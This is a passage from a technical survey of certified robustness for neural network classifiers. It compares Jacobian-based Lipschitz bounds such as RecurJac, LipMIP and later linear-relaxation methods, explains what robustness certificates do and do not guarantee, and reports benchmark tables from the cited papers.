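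The rewriting can introduce its own dependency problem. The expression σ(h₂) − σ(−h₂) always has derivative 1 with respect to h₂, because exactly one of the two ReLUs is active. If h₂ can have either sign, RecurJac treats the two ReLUs as independent, so its range for this part of the derivative is [0, 2]. When the pooling follows a ReLU layer, h₂ is never negative, and pre-activation bounds that reflect this determine which ReLU is active.

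GELU, an activation function common in language models, violates the condition on the derivative. GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The function is slightly below zero for negative z, and its derivative is negative for z below about −0.75, with a minimum of about −0.13.

RecurJac's interval rule for entries of uncertain sign is no longer sound when the activation derivative can be negative. Suppose y lies in [−1, 10], the activation derivative d lies in [−0.1, 0.5], and the weight is 1. The rule multiplies the limits of y by the largest derivative, which gives a lower limit of 0.5·(−1) = −0.5. But y = 10 and d = −0.1 give −1, which is below that limit. Ordinary interval multiplication, which takes the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products, would fix the rule. The merging step would need no change, because when y has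 a definite sign the extreme value still lies at one end of the range of d.

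## What does a certificate guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Suppose RecurJac certifies a radius r for an image x in a chosen norm. The certificate then states that

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r,

where F(x) is the label the network gives to x. Here x is the array of numbers that enters the network's first layer, and δ is an array of the same size added to it. The statement covers every point of the ball, so it makes no difference how an attacker looks for δ. A better search algorithm still has to search the same ball, and there is no changed label in it to find. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with defences designed against particular attacks, which have tended to fail once someone tried a different attack.

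The ball usually contains arrays that aren't images. For example, if a pixel is already black, some perturbations give it negative brightness. No camera produces such an input, but the certificate covers it anyway, and this can only make r smaller than necessary.

Each certificate applies to one input and one set of weights, so a second photograph of the same object needs its own computation. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot have the same positive radius at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels. Methods that aim at a guarantee for all inputs at once, which Cullen and colleagues call global robustness, therefore let the classifier abstain in a strip between the classes. Two inputs within the chosen distance of each other then never get different labels, though one or both may get no label.

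The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round, a gap discussed in a later section.

### Norms and units

A certificate in one ℓp norm implies a certificate in any other, but often a much weaker one. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has d = 3,072 numbers. If the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5, the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, because changing every number by 0.009 produces an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps, that is a little over two steps. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.009 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.009, since an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single number, so converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and back shrinks the radius by a factor of about 55.

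Some changes that people barely notice are large in all of these norms. For example, moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel turns some pixels from black to white, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations and translations.

The units of a certified radius matter as much as the norm. Most image classifiers receive normalised pixel values, which software computes by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for red, green and blue. A perturbation of 0.1 in the normalised green channel is a change of 0.1 × 0.1994 ≈ 0.02 in raw brightness, or about 5 steps out of 255. Someone who mistook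 the 0.1 for raw brightness would claim a radius of more than 25 steps. The mean doesn't affect the radius, because it cancels when we subtract one input from another.

The three standard deviations differ slightly, so a ball in normalised units is a slightly stretched shape in raw units. Multiplying by the smallest of them is safe, so a normalised radius r, in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, guarantees a raw radius of 0.1994r. Cohen and colleagues avoided the conversion by making normalisation the first layer of their network, so their radii were already in raw pixel units.

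### Stability and correctness

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently classifies a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood of that input. Certifying correctness would require the input's true label, which is not available for a new input.

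Cullen and colleagues use the extreme case, a constant classifier, to show that certificates can be both plentiful and worthless. In the terms used here, its Jacobian is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. It therefore gets a certificate of any radius at any input, even though it misclassifies every image outside its one class.

An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. In the small network from the earlier sections, the input x = 0 has a margin of 0.6 and a certified radius of 0.3. Suppose an attacker who can make larger changes moves the input to x = −1. The margin there is −0.4, so the rival class wins. Within 0.5 of this point the slope lies between −1 and 1, which certifies the wrong label to a radius of 0.4, larger than the radius at the original input. Cullen and colleagues allow that altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii,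 because attacks often stop just past the boundary, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing.

They argue from such cases that a certificate alone gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input. That is right, but a certificate is still useful if we know how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose that limit is ε, and the input that arrives has a certified radius greater than ε. The original input must then lie inside the certified ball around the altered one, so the network gives both the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error. This reasoning assumes that the attacker stays within ε, which no calculation on the network can check.

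### Counting certificates over a test set

Researchers summarise many certificates in one number, the certified robust accuracy. For a fixed radius ε, this is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Computing it requires true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have for its inputs.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and robust at ε, whether or not anyone can prove it. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on this share. An attack gives an upper bound, because a correctly classified image is not robust if the attack succeeds on it within distance ε. If 40% of images are correctly classified and certified, and 55% are correctly classified and survive the attack, robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. The 15% of images that survive the attack but are not certified may or may not be robust.

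Cohen and colleagues' results for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 show how the measure behaves. They smoothed classifiers with four levels of noise and certified them at several ℓ2 radii. The table shows the three highest noise levels, and its last row adds the constant classifier, which gets about one image in ten right.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
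| Noise level 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| Noise level 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| Constant | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At radius 0 the measure equals ordinary accuracy. More noise lowers it there but raises it at large radii, so which classifier is best depends on the radius chosen. The constant classifier scores badly at small radii, as it should, yet at radius 1.5 it beats two of the three smoothed classifiers in the table and comes close to the third. A certified accuracy of 14% therefore says very little on a ten-class problem. (Cohen and colleagues call their figures approximate, since each of their certificates can fail with a probability of up to 0.001. Jacobian bounds carry no such probability.)

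The count holds for the test images, but it is only a statistical estimate for new images, and a poor one if they come from a different source.

### Why a missing certificate is not an attack

At x = 0, no perturbation smaller than 0.6 changes the small network's label. The product of the layer norms certifies a radius of 0.075, Fast-Lip 0.2 and RecurJac 0.3. All three methods therefore fail to certify the input against perturbations of size 0.5, even though no attack of that size exists. Brau and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if it may answer "unknown" in such cases.

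Better bounds on the slope would not close the gap between 0.3 and 0.6, because RecurJac's constant of 2 is already the best possible on the ball. The gap remains because a Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope to every direction, and here the steepest slope is on the side where perturbations do not change the predicted class.

The certificate equals the true distance only if the margin falls at the full rate L all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to do this, called signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance to the boundary. Ordinary networks do not come close to this. Brau and colleagues found that the margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, fell from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image. Any valid Lipschitz constant for that margin on a ball reaching the boundary must be at least 10.2/0.07,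 or about 146. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around a CIFAR-10 image, so a large margin does not by itself indicate robustness.

The integral over growing balls from the previous section recovers some of the lost radius. Zhang and colleagues prove it by cutting the straight line from the centre to a perturbed input into short pieces. A piece that ends at distance t from the centre lies inside the ball of radius t, so the output changes along it by at most L(t) times the piece's length. Adding up these bounds gives the integral as the pieces shrink.

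Integrating a slope bound that grows with distance can certify a larger radius than using one constant for the whole ball. For example, if the margin is m(x) = 1 − x² and the input is x = 0, the steepest slope within distance t is L(t) = 2t. Using one constant for a ball of radius R certifies a radius of min{R, 1/(2R)}, which is at most 0.71 (at R ≈ 0.71). The integral of L from 0 to r is r², which stays below the margin of 1 until r = 1, the exact distance to the boundary. A program that divides this radius into 30 equal steps and uses the larger endpoint value of L on each step certifies 0.98.

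The integral does not improve the radius for the small network at x = 0. Every ball around zero includes points on the right where the slope is 2, so L(t) is 2 from the start and the radius remains 0.3. Growing the ball gradually helps when the steep parts are far away, but not when they are close by in a harmless direction.

### What the signs of the derivatives prove

RecurJac's range for each derivative contains more information than the Lipschitz constant because it keeps the sign. On the ball of radius 0.6 around zero, the small network's derivative lies in [1, 2]. Since the derivative is positive, the margin increases with x and is lowest at the left end, x = −0.6, where it is zero. Every point strictly inside the ball therefore has a positive margin, which proves the full radius of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

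The same argument works with many inputs and the ℓ∞ norm, whose ball is a box. If the derivative of the margin with respect to each input has a definite sign throughout the box, the margin is lowest at one particular corner. Evaluating the network there shows whether the margin over that rival class stays positive throughout the box. For an image, the sign condition must hold for hundreds or thousands of inputs.

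RecurJac can also certify that a ball contains no stationary point of a score, which is a point where all the score's derivatives are zero, such as a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point. It only has to prove that one derivative stays above zero, or stays below it, throughout the ball. The proof also covers the kinks of ReLU networks, because the range RecurJac computes contains every value in the Clarke Jacobian. With no stationary point inside, the lowest score in the ball must be on its surface, and a gradient-based search can't stall at a stationary point on the way there.

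The test can fail to certify a region that has no stationary point. For example, suppose a network with two inputs has the Jacobian row (3s − 1, 2 − 3s), where s in [0, 1] is the derivative of an uncertain ReLU. Both entries range over [−1, 2], so neither has a definite sign. But they always sum to 1, so they can't both be zero.

The absence of stationary points does not make a classifier robust. A score that changes steeply everywhere has no stationary points, yet its margin may vanish after a tiny perturbation. A constant classifier has the largest possible certified radius, even though every input is a stationary point. Zhang and colleagues present the test as a way to study the shape of the function that an attack, or any other optimisation, searches.

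Zhang and colleagues applied the method to networks of 2 to 10 layers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each hidden layer had 20 neurons with leaky ReLU activations of slope 0.3, and every network reached at least 96% accuracy on validation images. For 500 images of the digit 1 that all the networks classified correctly, they recorded the largest radius around each image within which at least one derivative of the score for "1" provably never reached zero. The average radius shrank steadily as depth increased. It was infinite for the two-layer network, so that network's score for "1" has no stationary point anywhere.

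The infinite radius depends on the activation function. In a two-layer network, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is a sum of weight products, each multiplied by an activation derivative between 0.3 and 1. If the positive products for some pixel add up to 10 and the negative ones to −2, the derivative is at least 0.3·10 − 2 = 1 for every input. One such pixel is enough to give all 500 images an infinite radius. With ordinary ReLU, whose derivative can be 0, the lower bound over all inputs would be −2, and the test would fail.

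Zhang and colleagues interpret the shrinking radius as a sign that the closest adversarial example becomes harder to find as networks get deeper. The experiment can't establish this, because each recorded radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest stationary point. RecurJac's bounds also become looser with depth, which would shrink the radii even if the stationary points stayed at the same distance. Separating the two effects would require searching for actual stationary points near the same images and comparing their distances with the certified radii.

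## How tight are the bounds, and how have they been improved?

RecurJac's ranges contain every true derivative, but they can be much wider than necessary. A Lipschitz constant that is ten times too large can shrink the certified radius by a factor of ten. On some very small networks whose exact constants are known, RecurJac's result is within 1% of the exact value. On deeper networks, it can be worse than the product of the layer norms. Later methods remove part of this looseness, mostly by replacing intervals with linear bounds.

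### Why exact constants are out of reach

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the Lipschitz constant of a margin is the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) that finding this maximum is equivalent to the NP-complete problem Max-Cut, even with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Every known exact algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

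A network built from a connected graph shows the connection. Each node of the graph gets one input and one hidden neuron. Hidden neuron i weights input i by the number of edges at node i, the inputs of neighbouring nodes by −1, and all other inputs by 0. The network has no biases, and its output is the sum of the hidden neurons.

Suppose the neurons in a set S are on and the others are off. The derivative with respect to a node's input is the number of its edges that leave S if the node is in S, and minus the number of its edges that lead into S if it is not. The absolute values add up to twice the number of edges between S and the rest, so the gradient is steepest when S cuts the most edges. Every division of the nodes into two non-empty groups occurs as an on/off pattern at some input. Because there are no biases, it also occurs at inputs arbitrarily close to zero, so finding the steepest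 gradient in a small ball around zero is no easier than finding it over the whole space.

For a triangle, the best cut crosses two edges, so the largest ℓ1 norm is 4. Each of the three derivatives ranges from −2 to 2, and RecurJac finds these ranges exactly. Because none of the derivatives has a fixed sign, RecurJac adds their largest absolute values and returns a bound of 6. With one hidden layer, it is easy to bound each derivative but hard to determine which ones can reach their extremes at the same point.

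A polynomial-time algorithm for Max-Cut guarantees a cut about 88% as large as the best one, but the inapproximability result of Jordan and Dimakis rules out any such guarantee for ReLU networks in general. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier.

### Exact constants for tens of neurons

Jordan and Dimakis also gave an exact algorithm, LipMIP, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. The program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with a 0-or-1 variable for whether each uncertain ReLU is off or on.

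The Jacobian contains products of switches with other unknown quantities, which are not linear. The standard remedy is to give each product its own variable. If p stands for a·y, where a is a switch and y lies in [l, u], the inequalities

l·a ≤ p ≤ u·a  and  y − u(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ y − l(1 − a)

force p = 0 when a = 0 and p = y when a = 1. Similar inequalities tie each switch to the sign of its pre-activation, and through it to the input x.

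That link to x makes the answer exact. On the small network's ball of radius 2, RecurJac's range of [−2, 4] allows for an impossible combination of switches. The link excludes that combination, so a mixed-integer program finds the true range of [−1, 4].

The solver searches through the switch settings and keeps an upper bound that falls as it runs, so stopping early still gives a sound bound, though often a loose one. Shi and colleagues ran LipMIP on networks with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer. It took 7 seconds for two layers and 382 for four. For eight layers, its upper bound after 1,000 seconds was 18,938, about a hundred times the product of the layer norms.

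LipMIP's running time depends on the size of the ball as well as the size of the network. On a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, it finished in 8 seconds for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and in 404 seconds for 0.05. For 0.1, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. A larger ball leaves more ReLUs that could be either on or off, and each one adds a binary variable to the search.

### What RecurJac achieved

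Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac on four much larger networks. Three classify MNIST digits: a ten-layer leaky ReLU network with 20 neurons per layer, a five-layer tanh network with 50 neurons per layer, and a seven-layer ReLU network whose hidden layers shrink from 1,024 neurons to 32. The fourth is a ten-layer ReLU network for CIFAR-10 whose hidden layers shrink from 2,048 neurons to 128. They chose one image at random from each data set and bounded the Lipschitz constant on ℓ∞ balls of increasing radius around it.

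On small balls, RecurJac's constants were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. As the ball grew, the constants levelled off at the value for the worst activation pattern, which is valid over the entire input space. Even this global value was orders of magnitude smaller than the product of the layer norms. The comparison used only one image per data set, so it provides little evidence of how much the gain varies between inputs.

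The product is sometimes looser than it has to be. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used 1 as the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, whose steepest slope is 1/4. Using 1/4 instead divides the product by 4⁴ = 256 in a five-layer network with four sigmoid layers.

On the CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds to compute one Lipschitz constant on a single processor core. RecurJac's backward version took about four times as long, well under the tenfold slowdown possible for a network of that depth. The slower of its two forward versions, which starts after the first layer to save memory, took five hours.

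Zhang and colleagues computed certified radii for MNIST networks with three and four layers and 1,024 neurons per layer. They trained one version of each network normally and another adversarially, on images that an attack had altered by up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the radius, averaged over 100 images, within which the class with the second-highest score provably cannot overtake the correct one.

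| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Ordinary | 0.0180 | 0.0226 |
| 3 layers | Adversarial | 0.0964 | 0.1157 |
| 4 layers | Ordinary | 0.0160 | 0.0210 |
| 4 layers | Adversarial | 0.0423 | 0.0735 |

RecurJac's advantage is 20% to 31% in the first three rows and 74% in the last. This is much smaller than in the other experiment, at least partly because these networks are shallow and Fast-Lip's disadvantage is greatest on deep ones. Each radius covers a single rival class, but a full certificate needs the smallest radius over all nine, which cannot be larger.

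Zhang and colleagues take the larger radii of the adversarially trained networks as a sign that adversarial training is an effective defence. The radius grew by a factor of 3.5 for the four-layer network and 5 for the three-layer one, but a radius of 0.0735 is only about a quarter of the 0.3 that the training aimed at. Because the experiment includes no attacks, we can't tell how much of this gap comes from actual weakness in the network and how much from looseness in the bound.

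### Where the looseness comes from

Some of the looseness comes from the pre-activation ranges that RecurJac takes from CROWN. Each linear bound CROWN uses adds some error, so the ranges widen with depth and more of them contain zero, which leaves more ReLU derivatives uncertain.

RecurJac then loosens the bound further by letting these derivatives vary independently and by using intervals for entries of unknown sign, which become more numerous as more derivatives are uncertain. The last step, adding up absolute values, can loosen the bound still more, as in the triangle.

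### The Jacobian as a second graph

Much of the loss from unknown signs is avoidable. Software represents a network as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries a result from one operation to the next. Training software already extends this graph with a backward part that computes derivatives. Shi and colleagues add a similar part that computes the rows from Yₙ back to the Jacobian Y₁, and then the Jacobian's norm. The added part takes its switches from the pre-activations in the original graph.

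The norm of the Jacobian is now the output of a larger graph, so bound propagation can limit it just as CROWN limits the output of a network. Each nonlinear operation needs a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound it from above and below over the range of its input. The nonlinear operations in the Jacobian computation are the absolute values in the norm and the products of a derivative entry with an activation derivative.

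The absolute value needs only a linear upper bound. If a Jacobian entry J lies in [−1, 3], RecurJac bounds |J| by the constant 3. Shi and colleagues use the line through (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 0.5J + 1.5. This bound equals 3 only at J = 3, and is 1.5 at J = 0.

The product needs more care. Let y be an entry of Yᵢ₊₁ with the range [p, q], and let d be an uncertain ReLU derivative in [0, 1]. Whatever d is, the product yd lies between min(y, 0) and max(y, 0). If y has a definite sign, these limits are already straight lines. If p < 0 < q, each has a kink at zero, and the upper one is the ReLU function itself. Drawing straight lines between their endpoints gives

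−p(y − q)/(q − p) ≤ yd ≤ q(y − p)/(q − p).

For y in [−1, 1], the product lies between the lines (y − 1)/2 and (y + 1)/2, which are 1 apart everywhere. RecurJac's interval for the same product, [−1, 1], is twice as wide.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter at any point inside the range. A valid lower line can be at most p at y = p, because d may be 1 there, and at most 0 at y = q, because d may be 0 there. The lower line given earlier reaches both limits, so any other valid lower line lies below it everywhere between p and q. The same reasoning works for the upper line.

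A variant of the small network shows the effect. With last-layer weights (2, −1) and x in [−0.5, 1.5], the derivative is 2y₁ − d₂y₂, where y₁ and y₂ both equal 2t − 1 and the switches t and d₂ are uncertain. Both y₁ and y₂ therefore lie in [−1, 1], and RecurJac, which uses intervals, returns [−3, 3].

The lower line for the product gives d₂y₂ ≥ (y₂ − 1)/2, and therefore

2y₁ − d₂y₂ ≤ 2y₁ − 0.5y₂ + 0.5.

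The right-hand side still contains y₁ and y₂, so the next step can substitute 2t − 1 for both. The result is 1.5(2t − 1) + 0.5, which is at most 2, and the same steps give a lower limit of −2. The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 3 to 2, which is exact because the slope beyond x = 1 is 2.

### RecurJac as a special case

RecurJac's two rules correspond to two choices of lines. Where y is certainly positive, the lines are 0 and y, with slopes 0 and 1. Multiplying by either slope is the same as replacing d with an endpoint of the derivative's range, so propagating these lines backwards merges two weight matrices as RecurJac does.

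Where the sign of y is unknown, RecurJac's interval amounts to two horizontal lines, at p and q. Their slope is zero, so the bound no longer depends on y, and propagation along that path stops, leaving only a constant. Shi and colleagues prove, layer by layer, that their procedure computes the same Jacobian bounds as RecurJac if it uses these horizontal lines, even for neurons with a fixed derivative, and both methods start from the same ranges for the activation derivatives.

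The method extends to other activation functions. If the activation derivative lies in [a, b], its product with y is at most max(ay, by) and at least min(ay, by), and straight lines between the endpoints enclose both. These formulas remain valid when a is negative, so they would also cover GELU, for which RecurJac's interval rule fails.

### Splitting neurons

When time allows, Shi and colleagues tighten the result with branch and bound. They choose an uncertain ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where its pre-activation is below zero and one where it is above. Its derivative is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so that neuron needs no relaxation in either case. The program bounds the norm in both cases, and the larger bound is valid for the whole ball. It then splits the cases with the largest bounds again.

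The choice of neuron matters, because n splits can produce 2ⁿ cases. Shi and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying the estimated gap between its two lines by its coefficient in the final bound, then split the neuron with the highest score.

They tested the methods on networks of increasing depth, each with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer. The numbers are upper bounds on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, with running times in brackets.

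| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |
| LipMIP | 15.42 (7 s) | 12.32 (382 s) | 18,938 (stopped at 1,000 s) |
| LipBaB | 15.42 (6 s) | 13.74 (60 s) | 963.83 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 15.45 (17 s) | 13.95 (24 s) | 195.16 (42 s) |
| Shi and colleagues, no splitting | 16.00 (2 s) | 13.24 (9 s) | 35.64 (22 s) |
| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 15.42 (5 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 30.32 (60 s) |

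LipMIP's first two values are exact. RecurJac's bounds are 0.2% above the first and 13% above the second. At eight layers, RecurJac's bound exceeds the product of the norms, even though only RecurJac uses local information. Both bounds are sound, so a program can compute both and keep the smaller. LipBaB also splits neurons, but it bounds each case with plain intervals, and at eight layers a minute of splitting did not offset the looseness of those intervals.

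On two-layer networks, RecurJac's bound is slightly tighter than the one Shi and colleagues get without splitting. Their linear relaxation is guaranteed to be at least as tight as RecurJac's, but only if both methods use the same ranges for the activation derivatives. The two programs probably compute different pre-activation bounds, which can make those ranges differ.

Splitting does not always lead to the exact constant. The four-layer run ended after 16 seconds, well within its 60-second limit, with a bound of 12.36 instead of the exact 12.32. Each split changes the range of only one neuron, so combinations of switches that no input produces can remain at the end, which would explain the difference.

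Local bounds loosen as the ball grows, much as they do with depth. On the three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, every local method found the exact constant of 15.49 at radius 0.01. At radius 0.2, RecurJac gave a bound of 65.28, while Shi and colleagues' method gave 40.34 without splitting and 32.70 with it. The product of the norms, which doesn't depend on the radius, was 33.02. The best bound at that radius was 27.27, from LipSDP, a global ℓ2 method whose result was converted to ℓ∞ by multiplying by √16 and included only for reference.

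### Larger image networks

RecurJac's original program represents a convolution as a full weight matrix, most of whose entries are zero. Shi and colleagues process convolutions directly, so they can bound larger networks. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, they computed the RecurJac values below with their own program, using RecurJac's horizontal lines. The values are averages over 100 test images, and the times are for their own method without splitting.

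| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
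| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The first network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Each convolutional network has two fully connected layers after the convolutions. The larger CIFAR-10 network has about 94,000 hidden neurons. The advantage over RecurJac grows with depth, from a factor of 4 to a factor of 12 on CIFAR-10 and from 5 to 28 on TinyImageNet.

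Up to a minute of splitting reduced the first bound, for a network with 40 hidden neurons, from 688 to 397. It reduced the second, for a network with about 9,000, only from 5,473 to 5,459. A minute is enough to settle many of the uncertain neurons in the small network but makes little difference in the large one.

These constants are still too large for useful certificates on the deeper networks. With a constant of 1,049,448 for the whole vector of scores, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 10/(2 × 1,049,448), or about 0.000005. One brightness step is 1/255 ≈ 0.004, about 800 times larger. For the fully connected MNIST network, with its constant of 397, the same margin would certify a radius of about 0.013, or three steps, if the bound holds on a ball of that size. Shi and colleagues trained their networks without trying to keep the slopes small, so the constants may be large partly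 because the networks really do have steep slopes.

Jacobian bounds can prove the sign of a derivative even where the robustness radii they certify are poor. Shi and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 512 neurons per hidden layer to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range in the data, fixed the others, and checked whether the derivative of the high-income score stayed positive. Their method proved that the score rises with weekly working hours for 98 people and with age for 40, compared with 95 and 32 for RecurJac.

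Shi and colleagues' method still could not handle residual networks with tens of convolutional layers on full-size photographs. They also treat only the ℓ∞ norm, and expect their bounds to be much looser for ℓ2 because bound propagation bounds each neuron separately.

### Local ℓ2 bounds for deep networks

Semidefinite programming, the technique behind LipSDP, is better suited to ℓ2. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δz and Δh be the resulting differences in a neuron's pre-activation and activation. If the slope of the activation function lies between α and β, then Δh lies between αΔz and βΔz, so

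(Δh − αΔz)(Δh − βΔz) ≤ 0.

LipSDP looks for a number F and a weight λ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

‖Δx‖² − F‖Δf‖² + Σ λ(Δh − αΔz)(Δh − βΔz) ≥ 0

for all possible differences, where Δf is the change in the output. The sum can't be positive, so ‖Δx‖² ≥ F‖Δf‖², and 1/√F is a Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is quadratic, which turns the condition into a requirement on the eigenvalues of one large matrix. The matrix covers all layers at once, and solving for it becomes very expensive as the network gets deeper.

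*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) makes this approach local and breaks the large problem into a chain of small ones. LipSDP uses the same slope bounds α and β for every neuron (0 and 1 for ReLU), while ECLipsE-Gen-Local narrows them for each neuron. If a pre-activation has Lipschitz constant L on a ball of radius R, it stays within LR of its value at the centre, and this range limits the slope of the activation. The calculation runs from the first layer to the last and needs no pre-activation bounds from another method.

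Each small problem involves the weights of two consecutive layers, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. The program fixes each layer's λ weights without using information from beyond the next layer. The resulting bound is sound but can be larger than one found by solving for all layers jointly. Of the three variants, the most accurate has one λ per neuron, a faster one has a single λ per layer, and the fastest replaces the semidefinite programs with explicit formulas.

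Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on randomly generated networks of up to 70 layers with 120 neurons each, far deeper than the networks in the RecurJac experiments. On a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons each, the most accurate variant gave a constant more than ten million times smaller than LipSDP's. However, they could run LipSDP only by splitting the network into ten-layer pieces and multiplying the results. The comparison is also between a local constant and a global one, which favours the local constant most when the network is nearly flat around the chosen input.

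Shrinking the ball gives a better test of tightness, because a local Lipschitz constant is never smaller than the gradient norm at the centre. For a network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each, that norm was 0.0015, while the product of the layer norms was about 30 billion. The most accurate variant's bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and came close to the gradient norm on still smaller balls, so it is nearly exact for those balls.

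For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have small derivatives, the mean certified ℓ2 radius was 6.14 times the radius from the product of the norms. Xu and Sivaranjani did not run RecurJac or the method of Shi and colleagues, so their experiments don't show which method is tightest on a given network.

### Changing the network instead of the bound

A network with fewer uncertain neurons is easier to bound. Linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces some of a trained network's ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω and then trains the network further. A linear function has the same derivative everywhere, so it needs no relaxation. The certificate applies only to the altered network.

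Chen and colleagues replaced ReLUs that were often uncertain and contributed little to the output. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead chose the uncertain neurons that loosen the bound the most. Their score multiplies the width of a neuron's pre-activation range by the largest absolute weight connecting it to the neurons selected in the next layer.

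The method was tested on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the certified robust accuracy on 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, computed with the verifier αβ-CROWN. Certified training means training a network to make proven bounds on its outputs small.

| Network | ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
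| Certified training | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Grafting, lowest scores | 17.49 | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Grafting, highest scores | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

Grafting cut the constant to a quarter of its original value but lowered accuracy by nine points. The choice of neurons mattered much less than the grafting and retraining as a whole, since picking those with the lowest scores changed the certified robust accuracy by only three images in 1,000. Two newer forms of certified training reached higher certified robust accuracy on the same network, 57.0% and 58.3%, with an accuracy of about 71%. They took around three hours to train, while grafting without one of its optional steps took 39 minutes.

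Han and Kim also state a lemma that grafting a slope of at most 1 onto uncertain ReLUs never raises the local Lipschitz constant. This is false for the exact constant of some networks. For example, the function σ(x) − σ(−x), where σ is ReLU, equals x and has constant 1. Replacing both ReLUs with the identity, which has slope 1, gives x + x = 2x, which has constant 2. For slopes between 0 and 1, the lemma does hold if the constant is defined as the largest value obtained when each uncertain ReLU's derivative varies independently over [0, 1], because that range already includes the grafted slope. Grafting can therefore tighten a computed bound while making the function steeper.

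### Bounding the margin directly

αβ-CROWN, the verifier in Han and Kim's experiment, tests whether an image is robust by computing a proven lower bound on the margin over the ball, without using a Lipschitz constant. If the bound is positive, the label cannot change. This is the main alternative to Jacobian bounds for additive perturbations, where the attacker adds δ to the input.

The small network at x = 0 shows why it can do better. Within a distance of 1, the margin is 0.6 + x + σ(x), and the best possible Lipschitz constant of 2 certifies a radius of 0.3. A direct bound replaces σ(x) with a line below it. Any line through zero with a slope c between 0 and 1 is valid, so on a ball of radius R

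m(x) ≥ 0.6 + (1 + c)x ≥ 0.6 − (1 + c)R.

This also certifies 0.3 with c = 1, but with c = 0 it certifies 0.6, the exact distance to the boundary. Shi and colleagues note that verifiers can search for the best slope. Plain interval arithmetic on the margin, a poor direct method, certifies 0.2, the same as Fast-Lip.

The direct bound is tighter because it estimates only the margin's lowest value, so the steeper slope on the right does not loosen it.

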